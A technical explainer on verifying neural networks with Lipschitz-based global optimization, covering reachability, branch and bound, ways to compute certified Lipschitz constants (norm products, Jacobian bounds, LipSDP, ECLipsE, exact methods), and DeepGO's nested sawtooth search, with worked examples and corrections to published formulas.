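# Lipschitz global optimization for neural network reachability

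## The problem and the basic procedure

A neural network computes a fixed function from input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the position and speed of a vehicle, to output numbers, such as a score for each possible label or a steering command. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about that function for every input in some set. Testing cannot supply such a proof because the input space is effectively infinite (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*), and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on other inputs.

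Lipschitz global optimization relies on a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. This limit bounds the output between tested points, so a finite number of evaluations can cover a continuous region. The method needs little information about the inside of the network and can handle very large networks, but it scales poorly with the number of inputs that vary at once. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) named this as the restriction on DeepGO, the first of the tools described below.

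### The reachability problem

Let f be a network with n inputs and m outputs, let o be a function that turns the m outputs into a single number, and let w(x) = o(f(x)). A box is a set of inputs given by a lower and an upper limit on each input dimension. The reachability problem is to find the lowest and highest values of w over a given box. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) posed the problem in this general form in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, which introduced DeepGO. A procedure for finding minima is enough, since the maximum of w is minus the minimum of −w. Because w is continuous and a box has no gaps, w also takes every value between the two extremes.

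What the minimum means in practice depends on o. If o selects one output, the result is that output's range. Ruan and colleagues took a 14-by-14-pixel image of a handwritten 0 and let 8 of its pixels take any brightness while the rest stayed fixed. The network gave the original image a confidence of 99.95% for the label "0". They reported that this confidence ranged from 74.36% to 99.98% over the eight-dimensional box.

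For a classification-safety question, o is a margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. The label stays the same throughout the box exactly when the minimum of this margin is above zero. In the example of the handwritten 0, the output range is enough to establish this. Confidence in "0" never drops below 74.36%, so no other label can exceed 25.64%. A minimum confidence of 40% would not have decided the question, because 40% can still be the largest share. For an image of a 9, another network's confidence in the correct label fell as low as 1.8% over a box of the same kind, and the network classified the worst image as an 8.

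A controller leads to several such problems. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, study a system whose next state is Ax + Bf(x), where x is the present state, A and B are known matrices and the network f chooses the control action. They let o be one coordinate of the next state and compute its minimum and maximum over the box of present states. A state made of position and speed therefore needs four minimizations. The results form a new box, usually called an *over-approximation*, that contains every possible next state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the same one-step computation with a different bounding method.

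The new box usually contains some states that the system cannot reach. If the next step starts from this box, the extra states accumulate, which is called the wrapping effect. DeepNNC, the tool Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) present in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, instead treats the state at time t as a function of the initial state, so each time point becomes a separate minimization over the original box.

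Many other requirements can be checked the same way. Suppose the outputs must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For each input, let w be the smallest slack, the amount by which the tightest inequality holds. The requirement holds for every input in the box exactly when the minimum of w over the box is at least zero.

A finite search can't be expected to find the exact minimum, so the user also sets a tolerance, ε. Zhang and colleagues' definition accepts a reported minimum up to ε above or below the true one. A guarantee should therefore rest on the proved lower bound, not on the best value the search found.

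### The Lipschitz constant

A number K is a Lipschitz constant of w on a region if

|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region.

The double bars stand for a distance. If K is valid, so is any larger number, and the smallest valid K is the best constant. Ruan and colleagues call any valid K a Lipschitz constant, while some authors use the name only for the smallest.

A Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure distance. Of the three common norms, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes in all coordinates, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. For the function x₁ + x₂, the best constant is 1 in L1, about 1.41 in L2 and 2 in L∞. Combining a constant from one norm with a distance from another can give a false bound. For example, this function rises by 0.2 between (0, 0) and (0.1, 0.1), but multiplying the L2 constant by the L∞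 distance gives a bound of only 0.14.

The best constant also depends on the region. For the function x², it is 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 20 on the interval from 0 to 10, and no constant works on the whole real line. A constant that holds on a box holds on every part of it, so Entesari and colleagues can compute one at the start and keep it for the rest of the search. That constant may be larger than necessary on a small part of the box, so DeepNNC uses local constants for sub-intervals. Getting a valid constant from a network's weights is a separate problem.

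Once K is known, a single evaluation at a point c bounds w over a whole neighbourhood:

w(c) − Kr ≤ w(x) ≤ w(c) + Kr whenever ‖x − c‖ ≤ r.

If w(c) = 0.8, K = 2 and r = 0.1, we know that every value of w in the neighbourhood lies between 0.6 and 1.0 without evaluating w at any other point there.

### Split, bound, discard, refine

On a large box that bound is usually too loose to be of use, because Kr is large. The remedy is to cut the box up. The resulting procedure is a form of branch and bound, a standard scheme in optimization:

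1. Split the box into parts.
2. For each part, compute a number that w cannot go below there. Evaluate w at one or more points as well.
3. Discard every part that no longer matters.
4. Split the remaining parts again, normally starting with the part whose lower bound is lowest.
5. Stop when the bounds are close enough together or when they answer the question.

The minimum of w over the box lies in one of the parts, so the lowest of the parts' lower bounds is a lower bound for the whole box. The value of w at any point in the box is at least the minimum, so the lowest value found so far is an upper bound on the minimum. As the parts shrink, so does Kr, and both bounds converge to the minimum.

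The parts that can be discarded in step 3 depend on the user's goal. A search for the minimum can discard a part once its lower bound exceeds the best value found, since the minimum cannot be there. The search ends when the gap between the two bounds is at most ε. A search that only has to confirm w ≥ 0 can also discard any part whose lower bound is at least zero. It can end early if no parts are left, which confirms w ≥ 0, or if an evaluated point has a negative value and is therefore a counterexample.

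Suppose we want to know whether a function of one input, with K = 2, stays above zero between 0 and 1. Its value at 0.5 is 0.7, and the farthest point is 0.5 away, so the lower bound is 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.3. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't answer the question, and we split the interval in half. The left half has a value of 0.9 at its centre and a lower bound of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so it needs no further splitting. The right half has a value of 0.4 at its centre and a lower bound of −0.1, so we split it again. Its two quarters have values of 0.55 and 0.35 at their centres, which give lower bounds of 0.3 and 0.1. Both are positive, so the proof is complete after five evaluations.

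The same five evaluations show only that the minimum lies between 0.1, the lowest bound, and 0.35, the best value found. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search would have to continue, although it could skip the left half, where the function never goes below 0.4. Proving that a property holds by a comfortable margin often takes much less computation than locating a minimum.

The loop can use lower bounds from any valid bounding procedure, not only from a Lipschitz constant. *Closing the Loop* (2026) states it in this general form and distinguishes two ways of splitting. Input splits cut the box, typically in half along one dimension, while activation splits fix the state of individual neurons. The Lipschitz tools use input splits. Entesari and colleagues note that these suit low-dimensional inputs and that activation splits can be more efficient when the dimension is high.

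### Why gradient descent cannot finish the job

Gradient descent is the usual way to minimize a function of a neural network. It starts at some point in the box and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which w falls fastest. If it reaches a point where the safety margin is negative, it has found a violation, which anyone can check with one evaluation. But it can also stop at a local minimum when there is a lower one elsewhere. Restarting from many points improves the odds of finding the lower one, but failing to find a violation never proves that there is none.

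Zhou and her co-workers put this to an unusually direct test.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and right answers around them. They then attacked the networks with gradient descent, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a range of other attacks. They kept the 206 planted violations that every attack had missed. The inputs had only 10, 25 or 75 dimensions, so the number of dimensions does not explain the failures. In the two networks they examined more closely, the average distance from a violation to a correctly classified input was less than 0.001, while the input boxes extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. The experiment shows that strong attacks can miss existing violations, but not how often this happens naturally, because the training was designed to hide them.

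*Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) gives a general reason for this, in the setting of maximization. Whatever points a method evaluates before it stops, an otherwise flat function could have a tall, narrow spike between them, and the method would return the same answer with or without the spike. So no method can stop with a guaranteed accuracy if it knows nothing about how steep the function can be. If a Lipschitz constant K is known, a spike of height a (or a dip of depth a, when minimizing) must have a radius of at least a/K, so a dense enough set of evaluated points will include one inside it.

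Gradient descent is still useful inside the loop because it can find low values quickly, and a lower best value lets the search discard more parts.

### Sound, complete, and interval propagation

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. A sound verifier may still fail to reach an answer or report a violation that does not exist. For a Lipschitz verifier, soundness depends on K. If K is too small, the lower bounds are wrong and the search may discard a region that contains a violation.

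A verifier is complete if it can decide every question it is given when run long enough. Liu and colleagues define this as never returning "unknown" and reporting only real violations. A tolerance weakens completeness in borderline cases. If the minimum of w is exactly zero, the lower bound can approach zero indefinitely without reaching it, and a search that stops at ε cannot decide the question. Ruan and colleagues therefore attach an error bound of 2ε to safety decisions made with their method.

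Both words describe an algorithm on paper, and the program that implements it may not meet them. Zhou and colleagues used planted violations to expose false proofs from three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou. The first two shared a software library whose wrong assumption about one type of layer caused their false proofs, and its developers have since corrected the error. The field's annual competition has adopted the test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists a set of such problems in which every property is false, so a claim of proof probably means a bug.

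The main alternative source of lower bounds is interval propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. For example, if two inputs both lie between 0 and 1, the value of a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must lie between −1 and 2. The limits after the last layer form a box that contains every possible output, as *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) proves for networks that model a controlled system.

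### From one dimension to neural networks

Piyavskii and Shubert each published the Lipschitz search in 1972 for functions of one variable, long before it was used on networks. Their algorithm uses the constant K and all the points evaluated so far to bound the function, and next evaluates the point where that bound allows the best value. Bouttier and colleagues, who trace this history, add that choosing the next point can itself require a lot of computation in high dimensions.

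Ruan and colleagues applied the approach to network reachability in 2018 with DeepGO, which nests one-dimensional searches. ReachLipBnB (2022) used a simpler bound for whole boxes, and DeepNNC (2023) extended the approach to controllers in a feedback loop. Recent work keeps the basic procedure but changes how the bound is computed. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build networks with a prescribed Lipschitz constant and use branch and bound to verify that a controller keeps a system stable. They found that bounds based only on values and slopes were too loose for this purpose, so they also bound the second and third derivatives.

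## Computing a Lipschitz constant that is proved

A search that discards parts of a box needs a valid Lipschitz constant K. A certified constant is proved from the network's weights, whereas one estimated from sampled slopes may be too small. Methods for computing certified constants differ in how far their results exceed the smallest valid constant and in how long they take. They range from multiplying a few matrix norms to an exact computation that can run for hours on a network with 44 hidden neurons.

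A tiny network makes them easy to compare. Let ReLU(v) be the larger of v and 0, the most common *activation function* (the function that a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs). The ramp

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and then stays at 1. Its best constant is 1. Since f leaves every number between 0 and 1 unchanged, applying it ten times in a row gives the same function as applying it once, so the best constant of ten ramps is also 1.

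### Multiplying the layer norms

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds fixed numbers and applies the activation function. The fixed numbers cancel when we compare two inputs. The matrix can stretch the difference between them by at most its norm ‖W‖, and ReLU never increases a difference. A network with N layers therefore has the constant

K = ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_N‖.

The L∞ norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, the L1 norm is the largest such sum in any column, and the L2 norm is the largest singular value, which standard software computes almost instantly. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the product of the layers' L2 norms as a bound that requires little computation but is typically loose.

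For the ramp, W₁ is a column with entries 1 and 1, and W₂ is a row with entries 1 and −1. Each has an L2 norm of about 1.41, so the product of the norms is 2, as it is in L1 and L∞. This product is too large because W₂ stretches most when the two neurons move in opposite directions, but W₁ always pushes them in the same direction. Chaining ten ramps repeats the error ten times and gives a norm product of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

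Trained networks show the same effect. In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) trained small ReLU networks to compute the absolute value function, whose smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. Over 20 runs, the networks' exact constants averaged 1.15 and their norm products averaged 3.12.

For other activation functions, the calculation multiplies each layer's norm by the function's steepest slope. Ruan and colleagues give ‖W‖ for a tanh layer, which is right because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. For a sigmoid layer they give ½‖W‖, but ¼‖W‖ is already valid because the sigmoid s has slope s(1 − s), which is at most ¼, reached at s = ½. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses this limit. DeepGO's figure is safe but twice as large as it needs to be. The excess doubles with each sigmoid layer, so the constant is 32 times too large with five such layers and 1,024 times too large with ten.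 A box must then be smaller by the same factor for one evaluation to give the same lower bound.

The paper's constant for softmax, the final layer that turns scores into probabilities, has a different problem. It is the largest value of |xᵢ| + |xᵢxⱼ|, and the derivatives in the proof make sense only if the x's are the output probabilities. The proof bounds single entries of the layer's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, but the norm depends on whole rows. If ten labels each have a probability of about 0.1, the formula gives 0.11. That is enough in L2, but the Jacobian's L∞ norm is 0.18, so the printed constant is too small. Replacing it with ½ is safe in all three norms.

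### Bounding the Jacobian over a box

The norm product holds for every input, including inputs far outside the box. We can often get a smaller constant by bounding only the slopes that occur inside the box. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the input space, so its best constant on a box is the largest Jacobian norm among the pieces that the box overlaps.

One pass through the network bounds all these Jacobians at once:

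1. Run interval propagation over the box to get the limits of each neuron's weighted sum.
2. Give a ReLU slope 1 if its sum is always positive, slope 0 if it is always negative, and the interval from 0 to 1 if the limits do not settle the matter.
3. Multiply the weights and slopes through the network, keeping an interval for each entry of the Jacobian.
4. Replace each interval by its largest absolute value and take the norm of the resulting matrix.

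If the output is a single number, this matrix is a row U₁, …, U_n with one entry per input. For a box that extends rᵢ from its centre c in dimension i, the row also gives the bound

w(x) ≥ w(c) − (U₁r₁ + … + U_nr_n),

which takes account of inputs that have little influence.

On the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, the ramp's first neuron is always on and its second always off, so the pass gives a constant of exactly 1. From 2 to 3 both are on, so their slopes cancel and the constant is 0. From −1 to 2 both are undecided, so the slope lies between −1 and 1 and the constant is again 1.

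For ten ramps on the interval from −1 to 2, interval propagation gives a range of 0 to 2 for the first neuron and 0 to 1 for the second, and subtracts them as if they were independent. The result is −1 to 2 again, so every neuron in every later ramp is undecided too. In the second ramp, each neuron has a slope between −1 and 1 with respect to the original input. These slopes are also subtracted as if they were independent, so the computed range for their difference is −2 to 2. Each further ramp doubles this interval, and the final constant is 512. On the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, where no neuron is undecided, ten ramps still give exactly 1.

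Splittgerber measured a single pass of this kind over the whole input space, with no box to restrict the inputs. Each pass took less than 0.05 seconds. The bound was worse than the norm product on one ReLU network (15.22 against 14.27) and about a third lower on another (20,846 against 30,848). The approach is more useful on small boxes, where the limits determine the state of more neurons. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists such local bounds and exact computation as the two main lines of work outside semidefinite programming.

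### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019. It finds a Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm by considering all the layers together. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents it as a convex relaxation, meaning an easier problem whose solution is still a valid bound.

Take two inputs and follow the differences between them through the network. Let Δx be the difference between the inputs and Δy the difference between the outputs. For neuron i, let Δvᵢ be the difference between its weighted sums and Δφᵢ the difference between its outputs. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so

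Δφᵢ² − Δφᵢ Δvᵢ ≤ 0.

LipSDP looks for a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron, and for the largest number F, such that

‖Δx‖² + Σ λᵢ(Δφᵢ² − Δφᵢ Δvᵢ) − F‖Δy‖² ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and the Δφᵢ, whether or not the network can produce them. In the real network the sum in the middle is never positive. The inequality therefore leaves ‖Δx‖² ≥ F‖Δy‖², and 1/√F is a Lipschitz constant. The left side is a quadratic expression, and such an expression is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the best F under a condition of this type is a *semidefinite program*, for which efficient solvers exist.

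The ramp is small enough to do by hand. Write d for the change in its input, and a and b for the changes in the outputs of its two neurons, so that the ramp's output changes by a − b. With both weights equal to 2 and F = 1, the left side is

d² + 2(a² − ad) + 2(b² − bd) − (a − b)² = (d − a − b)².

A square is never negative, so LipSDP proves the constant 1. For ten ramps, we can add ten such identities. The intermediate terms cancel, so the constant is still 1, whereas the norm product gave 1,024.

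Splittgerber's exact Lipschitz constants for trained networks show how loose LipSDP's upper bounds are. On a small ReLU network, LipSDP gave 1.84, while the exact constant was 1.74. On three networks whose activation function sorts pairs of numbers, LipSDP's bounds were about 3%, 11% and 97% too high.

One variant of LipSDP is not safe to use. The 2019 paper offered a version, usually labelled "network", with extra constraints that couple pairs of neurons. On one of Splittgerber's networks it returned 5,895 when the exact constant was 10,802, and on another 1.30 when the exact constant was 1.74. He calls the value of 1.30 implausible and reports that LipSDP did not converge properly on the other network. But the coupling constraints are themselves wrong. They require that

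(Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ)² ≤ (Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ)(Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ).

When the ramp's input moves from 0.2 to 0.8, both weighted sums rise by 0.6, so the right side is zero. But only the first neuron's output rises, so the left side is 0.36. A program that assumes this constraint can therefore produce an invalid proof that the ramp's Lipschitz constant is 0. The other two variants, with one weight per neuron or one per layer, use only the valid inequality above.

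We can also restrict the program to a box. If we know the range of a neuron's weighted sum there, we can replace the slope limits 0 and 1 with narrower ones, and Xu and Sivaranjani prove that this never makes the result worse. Entesari and colleagues use this local version for ReachLipBnB and extend it to a controlled system, so that one program covers the whole next state Ax + Bf(x). For example, if the next state is x − ReLU(x), adding separate constants for the two terms gives 2, but the slope of the difference is never above 1, and a joint program can prove the constant 1.

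The drawback is the size of the program. Its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, and solving time grows rapidly as layers are added. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on networks with 30 to 70 layers, the standard variants exceeded the one-hour limit. A common remedy is to split the network into blocks, compute a constant for each and multiply the constants. This reintroduces some of the looseness of the norm product, because neighbouring blocks may not reach their worst cases together.

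### ECLipsE-Gen-Local and newer methods

Xu and Sivaranjani avoid the large program by working through the network one layer at a time. At each layer their method

1. computes a constant from the input to each neuron's weighted sum,
2. uses these constants and the values at the centre of the region to find the range of each sum,
3. narrows the slope limits accordingly, and
4. chooses the weights λ for that layer and passes a matrix that summarizes the layers so far on to the next.

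The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of layers. The most accurate variant, Acc, solves a small semidefinite program with a separate weight for each neuron. Fast uses a single weight per layer, and CF replaces the program with a formula. On ten ramps, with a region wide enough to leave every neuron undecided, CF gives a Lipschitz constant of 32, while Acc and Fast give 1.

The paper proves that all three variants return valid constants. But solvers work with finite precision, so a computed solution may slightly violate the proof's conditions. The implementation therefore checks each solution and uses a simpler variant if the check fails. One printed formula also needs correcting. For a tanh neuron whose sum lies between a and b, the paper gives the steepest slope as 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)). For a sum between −1 and 2, this gives 0.42, but the steepest slope is 1, at zero.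 The general definition just before the formula, the largest slope anywhere in the range, is correct.

The tests used randomly generated networks with five inputs and a ball of radius 1 around a fixed point. On networks with up to 25 layers, Acc was about as tight as full LipSDP or tighter, and its running time grew much more slowly. On larger networks, Acc was compared with LipSDP split into blocks of ten layers. Acc on one processor core took about as long as block-wise LipSDP on three. Their constants were usually similar but in a few cases differed greatly. With 40 layers of 100 neurons, for example, Acc's constant was more than 10⁷ times smaller. CF took almost no time in any test but gave looser results.

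A further test used progressively smaller regions around one input to a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The norm product was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre was 0.0015. The constants from Acc fell sharply once the radius reached 1/25, and those from Fast did so at 1/125. In the smallest regions, both came close to the slope at the centre, which is a lower bound on any valid constant.

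These enormous ratios come from deep random networks that are almost flat in the region tested. The gain was far smaller, though still substantial, on a trained network with three hidden layers that classifies handwritten digits, and this result is a better guide to what a user can expect. For that network, the radius within which the label provably stays the same was on average 6.14 times larger when computed with the local constants from Fast than with the norm product.

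More recent work has further reduced the computation LipSDP requires. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) compares several such methods. ECLipsE, the global predecessor of ECLipsE-Gen-Local, gave constants nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and its formula-only version gave looser ones. EP-LipSDP rewrites LipSDP as an optimization over eigenvalues and keeps the same optimal bound.

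### Exact constants

LipMIP (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) computes the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of a small ReLU network by solving an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU has a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Linear inequalities tie these variables to the input and to the slopes, and the solver maximizes the norm of the Jacobian. Linear constraints can also express this norm in L1 and L∞, so LipMIP covers those two norms but not L2.

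Splittgerber's ExLipBaB extends a 2021 branch-and-bound method that also works in L2. It bounds the Jacobian as described above, picks an undecided neuron, and splits the region into the part where the neuron is on and the part where it is off. A part with no undecided neurons has a single Jacobian, so its constant is exact. Ten ramps have 20 hidden neurons and over a million combinations of on and off, but only three combinations occur (for x below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1). The method can skip the rest because no input produces them. If the user stops it early, it still returns a valid upper bound on the best constant.

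The table gives Splittgerber's results in L2 for three trained ReLU networks over the whole input space. The numbers after each name are the layer sizes, starting with the inputs. The LipSDP results for the abalone and bike-sharing networks come from the unsafe "network" variant.

| Network | Norm product | One Jacobian pass | LipSDP | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (9-16-16-1) | 14.27 | 15.22 | 11.22 in 31 s | 11.21 in 21 s |
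| Wine (11-12-12-1) | 5.86 | 4.78 | 1.84 in 27 s | 1.74 in 37 s |
| Bike sharing (13-20-16-8-3) | 30,848 | 20,846 | 5,895 in 5 s (too small) | 10,802 in 10.9 h |

Doubling both hidden layers of the wine network to 24 neurons was enough to prevent the exact method from finishing within 12 hours.

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact L2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. This means no algorithm can compute it for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, unless a large class of problems believed to be intractable turns out to be easy. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result and extends it to L1, L∞ and the other Lp norms.

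Computing the exact constant, like other parts of the method, becomes harder as more inputs vary. A network with one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs has at most about nᵈ linear pieces, and checking them all gives the exact constant. With 100 neurons, this bound is about 10⁴ pieces for two inputs and 10²⁰ for ten. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

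Computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard even when the network has only one input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) builds a one-input network from a logic puzzle, which is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each possible answer to the puzzle has its own small interval of inputs, where the slope is proportional to the number of conditions the answer meets. Finding the steepest interval therefore finds the answer that meets the most conditions. Even approximating the constant to within a factor of 22/21 is NP-hard.

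A certified constant only has to be large enough, so none of this rules one out. But for networks with two hidden layers, approximating the best constant to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. A method as fast as LipSDP must therefore give very loose bounds on some networks, even if its bounds are tight on typical ones.

### Matching the constant to the search

The Lipschitz constant must use the norm in which the search measures a box. If a box extends r from its centre in each of n dimensions, its corners are r away in L∞ but r√n away in L2. An L2 constant must therefore be multiplied by r√n, which is 28r for an image of 784 pixels. The L∞ constant is usually larger, but the best L∞ constant never gives a worse bound on such a box than the best L2 constant, and it can give a much better one. For example, if a function of 100 inputs depends on only one of them, with slope 1, both best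 constants are 1. For r = 0.1, the L2 bound allows the function to change by 1.0 and the L∞ bound by 0.1. LipSDP provides only L2 constants, and converting one to L∞ multiplies it by √n, so the bound on the box stays the same. A Jacobian pass or LipMIP can give the L∞ constant directly.

Computing the constant for the one number that the search minimizes, instead of for the whole output vector, can also give a tighter bound. Suppose two labels have the scores 10x and 9x. The L2 constant of the pair is about 13.5, and the standard bound on the margin's constant multiplies this by √2, which gives about 19. But the margin is x, so its constant is 1. Entesari and colleagues attach the chosen combination of outputs to the last weight matrix and run LipSDP on the resulting single-output network. A margin over several rival labels needs one constant for each rival, and the largest of them is valid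 for the margin.

The last choice is whether to use one constant for the whole search or compute a new one for each box. On the larger wine network with the sorting activation function, Splittgerber found an exact constant of 4.23 over the whole input space and 3.32 on a box extending 0.1 in each direction. The smaller region also cut the running time from about six minutes to five seconds. Whether computing a constant for each box is worthwhile depends on how fast the method is. For the small wine network, a Jacobian pass took 0.015 seconds and LipSDP about 27. Over 10,000 boxes, the Jacobian passes would take two and a half minutes and LipSDP about three days. Entesari and colleagues avoid this by running LipSDP only once for each output direction.

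## Searching one input, then several: the DeepGO method

DeepGO handles a box with several inputs by solving many single-input problems. It solves each one with the Piyavskii–Shubert search, which is simple enough to follow by hand and gives a proven lower bound at every step.

### The sawtooth bound

Let w be a function of one input on an interval, and let K be a valid Lipschitz constant for it. Once we evaluate w at a point p, we know that

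w(x) ≥ w(p) − K|x − p|

for every x in the interval. The right-hand side equals w(p) at p and falls away with slope K on both sides, so its graph is a peak. Several evaluated points give several peaks, and the highest one at each x is the best bound there. Their outline is the sawtooth lower bound. It touches w at every evaluated point and drops to a sharp low point between each pair of neighbours.

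No higher bound follows from the same evaluations and the same K, because w could be the sawtooth itself, which has Lipschitz constant K and passes through all the evaluated points. Bouttier and colleagues make this point for the corresponding problem of finding a maximum.

Between two neighbouring points p and q, with p < q, one line falls from p and another rises towards q. They cross at

x = (p + q)/2 − (w(q) − w(p))/(2K),

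and their height there is

z = (w(p) + w(q))/2 − K(q − p)/2.

So w cannot go below z anywhere between p and q. The crossing lies nearer to the end with the lower value.

Ruan and colleagues build DeepGO's one-input search from these two formulas:

1. Evaluate w at both ends of the interval and compute z.
2. Take the pair of neighbours with the lowest z and evaluate w at their crossing point x.
3. The new point divides that interval in two. Compute a new z for each part.
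4. Set the lower bound l to the lowest z of all the intervals, and set u to the lowest value of w found so far.
5. Stop if u − l ≤ ε. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 3 has a shortcut because both parts get the same new low point, (w(x) + z)/2, halfway between the old low point and the value just found.

The search needs no separate step for discarding intervals. It never returns to an interval whose z is above u, because some other interval always has a lower z.

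### The search on |x − 0.3|

The function w(x) = |x − 0.3| on the interval from 0 to 1 has a minimum of 0 at x = 0.3, and its smallest valid Lipschitz constant is 1. Suppose we know only that K = 2 is valid.

The values at the two ends are 0.3 and 0.7, so the first lower bound is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The lines cross at 0.5 − 0.4/4 = 0.4, where w is 0.1. Both parts then have a low point of (0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.2. The search continues like this:

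| Evaluations so far | Newest point | Value there | Best value u | Lower bound l | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.075 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.1875 | 0.1125 | 0.05 | −0.075 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.3125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | −0.031 | 0.044 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the search stops after seven evaluations. By then only the stretch from 0.25 to 0.4 can still contain the minimum, because the low points of all the other intervals are above 0.0125. A user who only wanted to know whether w stays above −0.1 could have stopped after five evaluations.

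The lower bound does not change at the fourth evaluation because the intervals on either side of 0.4 have the same low point, −0.2, and the search must divide both before the bound can rise. Ruan and colleagues state that the bound rises strictly at every step, which is wrong whenever two intervals tie for the lowest z. The mistake is harmless because a tie delays the rise by only a few steps.

With K = 1, the same function needs only three evaluations. The first two give a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is the exact minimum, and the lines cross at 0.3. The third, at 0.3, gives the value 0 and closes the gap. Doubling the constant more than doubled the number of evaluations, even on an easy function and at a fairly loose tolerance.

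### Why the search always stops

While the search continues, u − l > ε. The line from p falls with slope K to height l at the new point, so the new point is (w(p) − l)/K away from p. Since w(p) is at least u, this distance is more than ε/K, and the same holds for q. Every new point is therefore more than ε/K from all the earlier ones. An interval has room for only finitely many points with that spacing, so the search must stop. When it does, the true minimum lies between l and u.

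*On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (2022), a paper on communication channels, proves that a modified version of the search also stops for a wider class of functions. For these functions, the limit on how much the output changes between two inputs can be any continuous, increasing function of the distance that starts at zero, instead of K times the distance.

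The convergence proof in the DeepGO paper has a correct conclusion but an invalid argument. It relies on the claim that lower bounds that keep rising and never exceed the minimum must converge to it. But a rising sequence can converge to a value well below an upper bound. For example, the sequence 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on never exceeds 2, but it converges to 1.

The proof also wrongly claims that the evaluated points eventually fill the whole interval. In the example above, the stretch from 0.55 to 1 has a low point of 0.025 after five evaluations, which is above the true minimum, so the search never evaluates another point there. Skipping such stretches makes the method faster than a uniform grid. The spacing argument doesn't depend on either claim, so the algorithm is still sound for any valid K.

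### Nesting the searches

With two inputs x and y, we can minimize over y first:

min w(x, y) = min over x of Φ(x), where Φ(x) = min over y of w(x, y).

Φ has only one input, so the sawtooth search can minimize it. To evaluate Φ at a given x, the method fixes x and runs an inner sawtooth search over y. With a third input, each evaluation inside the inner search is itself a search. Each further input adds another level in the same way, and only the deepest level runs the network.

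The outer search needs a Lipschitz constant for Φ, and the constant K of w is valid. To see why, take two values x and x′, and let y′ be the best choice of y for x′. Then

Φ(x) ≤ w(x, y′) ≤ w(x′, y′) + K|x − x′| = Φ(x′) + K|x − x′|.

Exchanging x and x′ gives the same inequality the other way round, so Φ changes by at most K|x − x′|.

Only one coordinate changes in this argument, and such a change has the same size in L1, L2 and L∞, so a Lipschitz constant for any of the three norms works. Each level can also use a smaller constant that bounds only the effect of its own input, such as one entry of the row U₁, …, U_n from a Jacobian pass. An input with little influence then needs few evaluations at its level.

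The argument also requires the input set to be a box. It reuses y′ at the point x, so y′ has to be allowed there too. Suppose that y may range from 0 to 10x, and that w(x, y) = −y. The smallest Lipschitz constant of w is 1, but the inner minimum is −10x, whose Lipschitz constant is 10. Grishagin and Israfilov's *Multidimensional Constrained Global Optimization in Domains with Computable Boundaries* extends nesting to sets like this one by letting the inner interval depend on the outer inputs. A verifier that does the same has to find a new constant for each outer level.

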